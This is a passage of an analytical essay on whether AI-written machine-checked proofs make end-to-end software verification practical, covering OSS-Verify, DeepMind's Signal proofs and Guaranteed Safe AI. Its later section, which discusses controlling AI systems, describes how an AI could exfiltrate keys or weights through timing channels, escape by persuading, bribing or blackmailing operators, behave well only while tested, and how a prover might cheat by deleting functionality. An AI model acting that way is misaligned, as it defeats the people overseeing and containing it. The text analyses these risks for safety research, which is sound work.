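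Publishing the fix then helps attackers target systems that haven't installed it, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote a working attack for more than half of them. After WordPress fixed two flaws in July, one firm rebuilt an attack from the published clues in six minutes, according to Pantheon's *The AI Exploitation Era*, and within about two days there were more than two dozen public versions and tens of thousands of attempts to use them. Pantheon sells the hosting it recommends as the remedy, but within four days the US government had also added both flaws to its list of those under attack.

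If an attacker needs *e* days after a fix appears to build an attack and an owner takes *d* days to install the fix, the owner is exposed for *d* − *e* days, or not at all when *e* is larger. The group that Ablon and Bogart studied typically needed 22 days to build an attack. Against attackers that slow, an owner who installed every fix within two weeks was safe from this danger. If *e* falls to six minutes, the same owner is exposed for almost all of the two weeks. PHP's developers had to publish their fixes on 21 October, a day before the planned announcement, because details had leaked on the 20th.

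After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised installing fixes within hours and connecting fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks attackers will benefit more from AI for now because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

This delay, which Ammann identified as a handicap for defenders, is a stronger argument for proof than the flaws themselves. Code that is already correct needs no fix, so attackers have no fix to learn from. This benefit extends only to the verified code, as PHP's runtime shows.

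So far, attackers have had little need to find new weaknesses. The NCSC said on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One would expect this if attackers take the easiest route in. The fourth premise hardly matters for organisations that leave known flaws open, but it does matter to owners who already handle ordinary security well, who are also the most likely to consider a proof.

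### Searching a proved target

OpenBSD, FFmpeg, Firefox and the other programs named here have no end-to-end proof, so their records show what AI attackers do to partly checked code, but not how they would fare against code with such a proof. The lean-zip test is the closest to a comparison, but its result owes more to the memory-safe language than to the theorems.

A more direct test would give a model a thousand runs against seL4, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenBSD. Supporters and critics of proof both expect any flaws to lie outside the proved C code, so the most informative results would be how many flaws the model found there and whether an attacker could reach them from outside the system.

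## Whether AI-written proofs make complete verification practical

Proved systems like seL4, which took about twelve person-years, are rare because proof has required so much work. This has long been the main practical objection to demanding complete proof.

AI models now write both attacks and proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected this to make verification mainstream, because a proof checker catches the plausible nonsense that language models often write. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. Galois likewise argues that verification can scale if AI can automate proof.

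Models can write proofs in bulk. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote 13 million lines of checked proof in 11 days, largely by itself. That is more than a million lines a day, while the seL4 group averaged about 76 lines per person per working day. The comparison favors Claude because its proofs are probably much wordier. Claude was also proving a mathematical theorem, while the seL4 group was verifying software.

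*Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, by the blockchain software company Category, gives a more ordinary example. One of the company's proofs took four person-weeks by hand in 2025. Category guesses that AI agents could now do more than 95% of that work, leaving about one day for a person.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and a formal-methods company called Theorem tried the idea on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) opens with something close to the strict position, that the standard defences are no longer sufficient and defenders need ways to prove that code is free of bugs. Carlini, who had helped test Mythos Preview, and Zeldovich, who had helped prove xv6, were among those who co-wrote it.

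A proof needs a specification, and most libraries don't have one. But projects that use OSS-Fuzz have already written harnesses, the short programs through which a fuzzer feeds strings of bytes to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, call the new project OSS-Verify and describe how it turns a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one RISC-V program. It also inserts extra checks that stop the program if it touches memory it shouldn't, or does something that the C language leaves undefined.
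2. A tool combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the statement by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof of the statement in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real flaw, it repairs the library. The tool generates a new statement for the repaired program, and Claude proves that instead.

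Writing *x* for the input and *e* for the operating system's responses and the layout of memory, the theorem has the form

for all *x* shorter than 64 MB and all *e* that the model allows, the harness ends normally on (*x*, *e*).

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share of them. A harness for the heartbeat routine would have exposed the missing comparison and the two-byte variable if each message sat in its own block of memory. The inserted checks stop the program when the copy runs past the end of the message, so Claude could not have proved that the program always ends normally.

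The project proved such theorems for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. It also found hundreds of bugs. Some had escaped detection for years, and some appeared only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try. For the libraries with bugs, the theorems apply to Claude's repaired versions, so users of the original code don't have those guarantees.

A prover that can change the program can cheat by removing functionality to make the proof easier. For example, a heartbeat routine that discards every message never crashes, just as a compiler that rejects every program satisfies CompCert's theorem. The project therefore penalised repairs, logged and audited every one, and gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs each repair affected.

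*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its title. Lim and colleagues put a typical proof that one harness never crashes at about 600,000 lines. That is about three times as long as the original proof of the whole seL4 kernel. At that length, proofs for 239 entry points would come to some 143 million lines, which roughly agrees with Smith's total. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

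Nobody needs to read those lines of proof, but generating them costs money because AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Lim and colleagues say the method still has to reduce the token cost of proofs, among other things. Reusing proofs when libraries share code could also save money, since Claude wouldn't have to prove the same routine again for each library.

### The program proved and the program in use

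These theorems apply at a lower level than most of seL4's because they cover machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But the code is for a RISC-V processor, and the program is single-threaded and statically linked, meaning one file contains everything it needs.

Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them to glibc, a shared system library, when a program starts. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge this. By the strict position's standard, then, the proof is end-to-end only for a program that hardly anyone runs. Someone who compiles the repaired source code for an x86 server has good evidence that the source is sound, but no theorem about the program on that server.

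The limit on input size matters less. A proof could succeed for a program whose 32-bit count of input bytes wraps around after four gigabytes, because that is 64 times the limit. But the limit is a setting, so the project can raise it by generating a new statement and repeating the proof.

Leip's employer, the security firm Zellic, worked with V12 on the same kind of proof for x86. They started in mid-September 2026, and on 30 October they published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof covering a complete run of an x86 Linux program built with glibc. Using glibc makes a program much harder to reason about. A routine that compares two strings takes 14 instructions in the simpler system library that OSS-Verify used. The glibc version used on Zellic's processor has 316, including 45 jumps. A plain C program built with glibc also runs about ten times as many distinct instructions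 before it reaches its own code.

The x86 theorem applies to one model of processor. On another, glibc might choose a different routine for comparing strings, which the theorem would not cover. The theorem also assumes that the operating system never refuses certain requests for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It does not rule out the program crashing or getting stuck during start-up.

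The seL4 group proved the C code first and dealt with the compiler later. Leip prefers to start from the machine code, because a model of the instructions is simpler than a model of a programming language and works for programs from any compiler. This makes the proof longer, but length matters less when an AI model writes it. Engineers can therefore choose a smaller trusted base, even if the proof becomes many times longer.

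### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind tried to prove stronger properties of a single library. On 10 November 2026 it announced AlphaProof Code, a group of AI agents that write specifications and proofs in Lean. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) applied it to libsignal, the standard implementation of the protocol that encrypts Signal messages.

Two people who start a Signal conversation first agree on a secret key through a handshake called PQXDH. A procedure called the Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the key as they exchange messages. The agents proved four kinds of property:

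- Handshake secrecy means that nobody else learns the key they agree on.
- Authentication means that each of them is really talking to the other.
- Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security means that after such a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once they have exchanged fresh secrets.

A simplified ratchet shows how the last two work. Let *H* be a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and let *r* be a fresh secret that both sides know. Each new key comes from the previous one by

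*k*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ).

A thief who has *k*ᵢ cannot run *H* backwards to find earlier keys, and cannot compute later ones without *r*ᵢ. But the program also has to erase old keys. A program that kept a copy of each key would deliver every message correctly and never crash, yet a thief could read the whole conversation. The kind of theorem in OSS-Verify would hold for such a program, but a theorem about forward secrecy should not.

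Chaudhuri and colleagues used two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that only the right key can decrypt a message, and covers every way an attacker could combine the messages they see. In a computational proof, the attacker is any reasonably fast algorithm, and the theorem limits its chance of success by assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. Nobody has proved that they are, so that assumption stays in the trusted base however much of the code is verified.

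One agent writes the specifications under human guidance. The agents that write proofs then work by themselves, but the system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms it against the approved specification. An agent that gets stuck therefore can't make its task easier by weakening the theorem, which OSS-Verify had to discourage with penalties and audits.

The work took four weeks, according to Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, and DeepMind says such tasks have previously taken expert teams years. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. (Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, the announcement published the same day, put the proof at "over three million lines".)

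The proofs revealed no new flaws in the code they covered, a less dramatic result than OSS-Verify's hundreds of bugs. But Klein and colleagues claimed that the main benefit of proof was knowing when you are done.

### Two old flaws put back

A proof could also succeed because the specification is too weak. To test for this, DeepMind reintroduced two flaws that developers had already fixed into a separate copy of the code. Schock reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered copy was insecure.

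The proof that the altered copy is insecure is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove it secure, which might have been due to the agents' lack of skill rather than the flaw. It shows that the specification forbids what the faulty code does. The test resembles Böhme's proposal to attack a system after proving it, except that here the attackers already knew what the flaws were. Two known flaws are a small sample, and they can't show whether the specification would also forbid a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of.

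### What the Signal theorems leave out

VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists four things excluded from the verification: group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, side channels, and the generation of keys. An attacker could target any of them. For example, if a phone's random numbers were predictable, an attacker could work out the keys even though every theorem remained true. Someone who takes over the app can read messages before libsignal encrypts them.

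The agents also did not verify the whole library. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the theorems cover a compiled test program that sets up two-person conversations and exchanges messages. The program contains unmodified libsignal code and runs on AArch64, the architecture of most phones. But Signal's apps are different programs and may call the library in other ways.

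AlphaProof Code comes closer to an end-to-end proof than OSS-Verify does, because it connects real security properties to machine code with no unproved compiler between them. It appears to meet the definition for the test program. But when a person sends a message from a phone, there are still unproved steps in the app that uses the library, the source of random numbers and the phone's operating system. Supporters of the strict position could call this an encouraging start, though critics could point out that an attacker skilled enough to break libsignal would probably try the phone first.

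### What a harness leaves out

OSS-Verify's theorems have a more basic gap, even for someone who cares only about crashes. A harness usually calls the library's functions in one fixed order, while other programs may call them in many. Lim and colleagues wrote a small library to show the consequence. It lets a program open a stream of data, read it in pieces and close it. The library keeps two numbers, the size of the data, *cap*, and the current position, *pos*. When a program asks for *len* bytes, the library copies

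min(*len*, *cap*) bytes, starting at *pos*.

This is correct for the first read, when *pos* is zero. The harness reads only once, so a proof that it never crashes succeeds for every input. But if another program opens a 64-byte stream and asks for 40 bytes twice, the second read copies 40 bytes starting at position 40, which runs 16 bytes past the end. The library should have copied min(*len*, *cap* − *pos*) bytes, which is 24.

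The programmer who uses the library usually chooses the order of the calls, not the attacker. But if that programmer reads input in pieces, as many do, the attacker only needs to send data of the right length. The theorem would still be true, and the owner might reasonably have thought it applied.

Lim and colleagues propose a "verification harness" that covers every legal use of a library. It treats its input as a list of instructions, in which one byte selects whether to open, read or close, and the next supplies a value such as the length. The harness skips any call that would break the library's rules, such as reading a stream that is not open. Any crash is therefore due to a bug in the library, and a theorem about the harness applies to every program that follows the rules.

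The rules have to come from somewhere. AI agents extract them from the library's code and documentation, and write the ones about order in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The rule that a program may read only from an open stream becomes

(¬read **W** open) ∧ **G**(close → **X**(¬read **W** open)).

Here **W** means roughly "until", **G** "always" and **X** "from the next step". In words, no read happens until the first open, and after any close, no read happens until the next open.

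Of the 32 libraries in OSS-Verify with published proofs, Lim and colleagues built such harnesses for 29. They compared the share of each library's public functions that the two kinds of harness call:

| Library | Original harness | Verification harness |
|---|---|---|
| zlib (compression) | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 (compression) | 33.3% | 100% |
| zstd (compression) | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap (capturing network traffic) | 9.4% | 88.7% |
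| cJSON (reading structured text) | 6.5% | 100% |
| Average of all 29 | 22.1% | 89.3% |

So on average, the existing theorems concern programs that use less than a quarter of a library's functions. The measure doesn't capture the order of calls, so a harness that scores 100% may still read only once. Lim and colleagues add that ordinary testing with the new harnesses found new bugs in these libraries, so the gap isn't confined to their invented example.

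Nobody has yet proved theorems about the new harnesses, which Lim and colleagues published as a challenge. The proofs will be harder, because a fixed series of three calls lets the prover follow the program step by step, while an endless variety of calls requires an invariant. For the small library, the invariant is

0 ≤ *pos* ≤ *cap*.

The corrected read preserves the invariant, since *pos* + min(*len*, *cap* − *pos*) is never more than *cap*. The faulty read can break it, so an engineer or a model trying to prove the invariant would find the flaw. For a real library, the invariants describe many linked structures in memory, and the prover has to work out those invariants from compiled code. So although Claude easily proved 239 fixed harnesses, proofs about whole libraries may be harder. The xv6 proof does show that AI agents can help with invariants for a small kernel.

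### Safe from crashing and safe from attack

A verification harness checks only whether the program reaches an error, so the resulting proof can miss a logic flaw, such as a login routine that lets in a user without a password.

Some harnesses check stronger properties. A harness for a compression library may compress its input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original input. A proof that this harness never fails establishes the same property that Morrison proved for lean-zip. The theorems about the 123 libraries therefore vary in strength, and a user has to read a library's harness to learn what "verified" means for it. Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, similarly complains that people use the word for many different things.

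The narrower theorems are still useful. Memory errors were the main target in the Mythos Preview tests, and proving that a program has none rules out the attacks that depend on them. OSS-Verify gives old C code something like the protection of a memory-safe language without a rewrite.

### How AI-written specifications go wrong

Lim and colleagues conclude that the difficult part of verification has moved from finding proofs to deciding what to prove. AI can write specifications too, but a proof checker can't verify that they express what people want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, distinguish two ways verification can fail: the model may not match the code, or the specification may not match the intention. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, but most of their evidence comes from other people's research.

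One test illustrates how a model of a system can differ from the system's code. Researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used distributed database, keeps its servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description from the original paper on the protocol. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such descriptions by leading AI models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

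Having an AI formalise software can still uncover bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model formalise some of the company's own software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Category found one of its bugs while modelling a design that nobody had yet implemented. But a theorem about a model of the code applies to the code only if someone proves that the two correspond, which Category later did for one C++ function. OSS-Verify and AlphaProof Code avoid this problem because their theorems are about the compiled program itself, so no AI has to describe what the program does.

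The other mismatch can affect any project. In one experiment that Tolmach and Klaus cite, researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately wrong algebra step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool translated the step into Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

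Unlike Jaeger and Hardin's contradictory specification, a mistake of this kind can survive an end-to-end proof. Suppose that a theorem has the form

if *A* holds, then the program is secure,

where *A* describes the circumstances in which the program runs. If *A* can never hold, the theorem is true of every program, including one that sends passwords to strangers. Extending the proof down to machine code doesn't help, because the machine code satisfies the theorem as well.

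DeepMind's test with the two old flaws offers some protection here. If no situation could satisfy the specification's assumptions, the faulty copies would also have counted as secure, and proving them insecure under the same assumptions would have been a contradiction. Engineers can also ask for a proof that at least one realistic situation satisfies the assumptions.

Other research cited by Tolmach and Klaus suggests that similar mistakes are common when nobody supervises the translation. When one AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean, 89.5% of its versions compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In a study of AI-written program specifications, some specifications accepted wrong outputs, others rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. A second model can therefore help review specifications, but many mistakes will remain.

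### Who reads 26,000 lines

The 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proof are only 0.4% of the 6.5 million. Schock reports that people had to review only about 1% of the code. But 26,000 lines is about three times the length of seL4's C code. By Heiser's rule of thumb, unchecked code of that length would contain between 26 and 78 mistakes.

The rule probably overstates the danger, because the prover can't finish the proof if the specification requires something the program doesn't do. Mistakes can still go unnoticed if they make the theorem too weak or model a processor without the real one's flaws. Engineers can look for mistakes in the processor model by running the same instructions on it and on a real chip and comparing the results. Leip regards getting the model right as one-time work, since proofs about other programs can reuse it.

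People have to read the rest carefully. Suppose a specialist can read and understand 100 lines an hour well enough to notice what is missing. Reading 26,000 lines would then take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, longer than the four weeks the whole project took. Pierce needed about a week for seL4's main theorem alone.

Teams that have used AI to write proofs report that getting the specifications right and checking them is still difficult. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct describes formalising results from a research paper. Preparing the trusted definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs and became the team's main bottleneck. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and the team spent most of its time revising them until a person could check them. In RiSE MSR's *Formalizing Data Structures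 and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), Microsoft researchers were astonished by how much correct code AI agents could produce, and named auditing specifications as the most prominent remaining challenge.

Lim and colleagues had an easier time with their harnesses, which are short and follow a common pattern. The harnesses needed only a light inspection and no rewriting. But the researchers left out two encryption libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each offers more than 2,000 functions. A harness covering all of a library's functions would be too large to review properly, and they thought people shouldn't trust a specification nobody had reviewed.

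### The cost that remains

If people spend a share *r* of the total effort on writing and reviewing specifications, and AI makes everything else free, the cost falls by a factor of

1/*r*.

Category's guess that agents could do more than 95% of a proof puts *r* below 5%, which would reduce the effort at least twentyfold. For the Little Bird helicopter's code, that would cut 120 person-years to six, which an aircraft manufacturer might well pay for. If effort grows with the square of the code's size, more than sixty person-years would remain. Both estimates depend heavily on a guess about one small proof, and they leave out the cost of tokens. But they show how much the economic argument for layered checking now depends on the cost of specifications, which better proof-writing models will not reduce by themselves.

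Small, stable components with precisely stated purposes benefit most from AI-written proofs. An encryption protocol has a public standard that specifies what it must achieve, and thousands of products can use the same proof. By contrast, a company's internal payment system may have no written statement of what it should do, and its rules may change every month.

Changes are also easier now, because an agent can repair a proof without waiting for one of the few human specialists. Lim and colleagues imagine agents one day doing this routinely as a library develops. But a proof about machine code needs repair more often than one about source code, because a new compiler version can produce different machine code from the same source. An agent may also need days to prove a repaired program, so someone fixing an urgent flaw may still release the change first and prove it afterwards.

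## Whether the argument holds when an AI system is the adversary

The AI models that find flaws and write proofs also work as agents, with access to files, networks and other programs. An agent may pursue aims its owner doesn't share, or an outsider may take control of it. In either case, the owner faces an adversary inside the system. How much a proof helps depends on whether it covers the software that confines the AI, the AI's own conduct, or code the AI wrote for people who don't trust it.

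### Software that has to confine an AI

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Its reasons include that people may be unable to monitor everything an agent does and that agents might try to exploit flaws in the systems they run on.

A proof about the software that confines an AI doesn't depend on any theory of how the AI works. seL4's integrity theorem covers every sequence of kernel calls, so it holds whether a criminal or a very intelligent machine chose them. Against proved code, greater intelligence helps an attacker only in finding false assumptions in the proof. In the closest test so far, the HACMS red team had administrator rights inside Linux and could not get past seL4. The strict argument therefore applies to an AI as it does to any capable attacker, except that the AI starts inside the outer layers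 of defence.

Most of the software that AI systems run on has no end-to-end proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a project with Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to build formally verified software for running language models. Several customers' queries may share one graphics processor (GPU), and failing to keep them separate could be very serious.

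Size is an obstacle here too. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* assumes that effort grows with the square of code size and takes seL4 as its reference, at 10,000 lines and 20 person-years. A program of *n* lines would then need

20 × (*n*/10,000)² person-years.

The formula gives 500 person-years for Firecracker, the 50,000-line program that Amazon uses to keep customers' virtual machines apart, or 50 if AI makes the work ten times faster. For Linux, with 40 million lines, it gives 128 million person-years, even with an optimistic estimate of eight person-years for seL4. These figures are for full correctness, and narrower theorems can take much less work. The formula gives about 600 person-years for the compression library zlib, yet Claude has already proved that a program built around zlib never crashes. But Linux is so far beyond what can be verified that anyone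 who wants to confine an AI by proof has to rely on a small proved kernel and leave the rest unproved, as the HACMS engineers did.

Hardware limits the guarantee of an end-to-end proof more when the adversary is an AI system than it does for most attackers. An agent that can write and run programs has the access needed for hardware attacks like Spectre and Rowhammer. AI models also run on GPUs, which read and write memory directly, while seL4's proofs assume that no device misuses that ability.

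The agent might also use timing to send information out. Suppose it can signal one bit a second to an accomplice by making a shared processor run faster or slower. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in just over four minutes. A terabyte of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, would take about 250,000 years, and even at a million bits a second it would take three months. So an owner who mainly fears that the AI will copy itself elsewhere can tolerate a leak that would be disastrous for secret keys.

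An AI could also escape through the people who operate the system. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail them. A correct kernel gives the AI more access if an administrator authorizes it, whatever the administrator's reasons.

How much to spend on such proofs depends on the stakes. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* suggests that the prospect of superintelligent AI could justify hardening a power grid far beyond what would be worthwhile against ordinary attackers. That weakens the economic case for layered checking, which assumes that attackers give up when the effort exceeds the reward.

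### The claim that proof is the only path

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, want much more than secure infrastructure. They argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at mental work in general. Their plan has three steps:

1. Use AI, including neural networks, to discover knowledge and algorithms.
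2. Have AI turn these into ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification for which people remain responsible.
3. Build hardware that refuses to run powerful code without such a proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify, so researchers would usually extract what a neural network has learned, rewrite it as a conventional program, and deploy that program instead of the network.

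Other machines would also require proofs. If terrorists asked an AI to design a virus, the design software would not produce anything that had not been proved safe for people. DNA synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety, and drones would not take off to spread the virus. An AI could not get past these barriers, however intelligent it was, because it "can't do what is provably impossible".

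The argument that only proof suffices relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and will use it if the AI is malicious.

For a finite machine with a complete description, if no proof of safety exists, then a violation does, because checking every state the machine can reach would in principle either find a violation or produce a proof. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2^(8,000,000,000) states, so a safe system may have a proof that nobody will ever find. The lack of a known proof therefore doesn't show that a violation exists. Tegmark and Omohundro partly anticipate this when they write that without an explicit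 proof, people would have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. This makes their argument, like the general case for proof, stronger as a claim about what people can know than about what will go wrong.

Gödel's theorem also applies only to the system as the axioms describe it. If the axioms leave out something the AI can do, a valid proof of safety may exist even though the AI can still cause harm.

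### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, try to bring the outside world into the description. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and two of the most prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
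- A verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

The verifier may prove that the AI never violates the specification, or only put an upper limit on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10, with fuzzing at levels 4 and 5. They think strong guarantees require at least level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much it has left unchecked.

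The case against relying on tests of AI systems resembles the one made by those who accept only end-to-end proof. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI adversary is also harder to test than ordinary software because it may recognise a test and behave well until the test is over.

The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. A policy proved safe for *n* steps should then be safe in reality with probability at least

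(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

A thousand steps are safe with probability 99.9% if *ε* is one in a million, but only 37% if it is one in a thousand. *ε* is difficult to justify because the model's average error rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often it would fail against an AI that wants to cause harm. Such an AI would look for actions on which the model is wrong, just as an adversary can choose inputs that trigger a program's rare flaws.

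They also reply that an AI capable of taking control would have to plan reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. That is plausible, but people need a model they can inspect, and the AI's own model may be unreadable. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem for human behaviour, since a readable and highly accurate model of people would amount to an AGI. They suggest allowing each person in the model a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. But the wider the set, the fewer useful actions the verifier can approve. If the model lets a person do anything with advice, the verifier can prove almost no advice harmless.

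Writing the specification is no easier. To require that a chatbot never give harmful advice, engineers need a definition of harm, which has disputed borderline cases, and a way to predict what people will do with the advice. A simpler measure might track harm well in normal use but fail once a capable AI optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can state what it means for a self-driving car to avoid collisions even if they can't define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

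### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that neither proposal will produce strong guarantees about the physical world in the near term. For example, engineers used a verification tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about a faulty transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

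Proving safety is harder still in biology. Dickson thinks a proof that a given DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require simulating a virus and a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also require data on the body's starting state. Google researchers had mapped one-millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at that level of detail would take 1.4 million petabytes.

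Even with a complete proof, a buyer would have to know that their DNA machine matches the proof's description, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware it runs on. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed sensors that detect tampering and erase a device's keys, but someone would still have to check that the sensors match the proofs about them.

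Dickson also doubted that AI would make the programme workable in time. It would probably help with proofs, but modelling and specification are harder. Omohundro replied that experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem supports that forecast. But Lim and colleagues found that the difficulty had moved to deciding what to prove, so the proof doesn't refute Dickson.

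### What the replies establish

One reader responded that Dickson had attacked a much more ambitious proposal than the one actually made. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and proving that requires no simulation of a human body. A machine could check each order against a list, and engineers could prove that it never makes anything on the list. That proof looks feasible, but it gives no protection against a new virus that an AI designs so that it isn't on the list. Stopping such an AI would require the stronger theorem that Dickson considers out of reach, and Tegmark and Omohundro did call for designs proved safe for people.

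Omohundro's own reply, in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, is that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers can design systems so as to make them verifiable. Nor does a proof need a full simulation. Omohundro gives the example of an oscillator, such as a mass on a spring. If the spring has stiffness *k* and the total energy is *E*, then conservation of energy implies that the mass never moves further from its resting point than

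√(2*E*/*k*).

This holds for all time, and nobody has to calculate the mass's path. Such shortcuts are common in engineering, and they make Dickson's estimates for simulations less decisive. But they depend on a simple quantity that controls the outcome, and nobody has found one for whether a virus will make people ill. Other readers pointed out that engineers mostly rely on approximations fitted to measurements because they can't derive the behaviour of materials from fundamental physics.

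A reader who supports proof-carrying code raised what seems to be the most serious problem, which arises even when no physics or biology is involved. Proving that a program resists attack largely means proving that it always behaves as intended. But suppose the program must also never harm another computer. Some old database server on the internet fails when it receives a certain series of normal requests. To rule out sending that series, the specification would have to describe the flaws of every server the program might reach, including flaws nobody knows about. An AI that finds such flaws easily could do harm while obeying every rule its owner had written down.

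When another reader asked whether Omohundro hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro answered that the aim was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. Engineers can specify the properties this requires, such as never leaking a cryptographic key. This is a retreat from the 2023 paper, which described AGI that provably never lies. The same reader thought protected infrastructure would be only a partial solution, because a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. Omohundro's long-term designs would require all AIs to operate under a single proved infrastructure, and getting every country and company to join cannot be achieved by proof.

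Doubts about proving how an AI will behave predate both proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as doubting that anyone could prove in advance that a practical AGI would stay close to its original goal. In June, NIST (2026) announced a related proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no conventional security model can make an AI system completely secure. NIST lists among its implications that there will always be some prompt that gets an AI to disregard its rules.

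Vassilev's result supports Tegmark and Omohundro's view that safeguards on a neural network are not enough against an adversary. It also makes it look even less likely that anyone could prove a general-purpose chatbot always follows its rules. But it does not rule out proofs about the software around the chatbot. Omohundro makes a similar argument about the halting problem. Although no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop, he argues that engineers only need to verify the programs they have designed for verification.

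Recent funding has gone to more tractable targets. Dalrymple worked at ARIA when *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared. In 2026 ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme invited proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and Keystone is one of the projects it funds. Such work could keep an AI from breaking out of its servers, but it does not address what the AI does through the channels its owners allow.

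### Code and proofs from an untrusted author

An AI doesn't have to be trustworthy to write a useful proof. The computer scientist George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in 1997 for people who want to run a program from a stranger. The host, which will run the program, publishes a safety rule. The author sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The host works out from the program and the rule what the proof must establish, checks the proof, and runs the program only if the proof passes.

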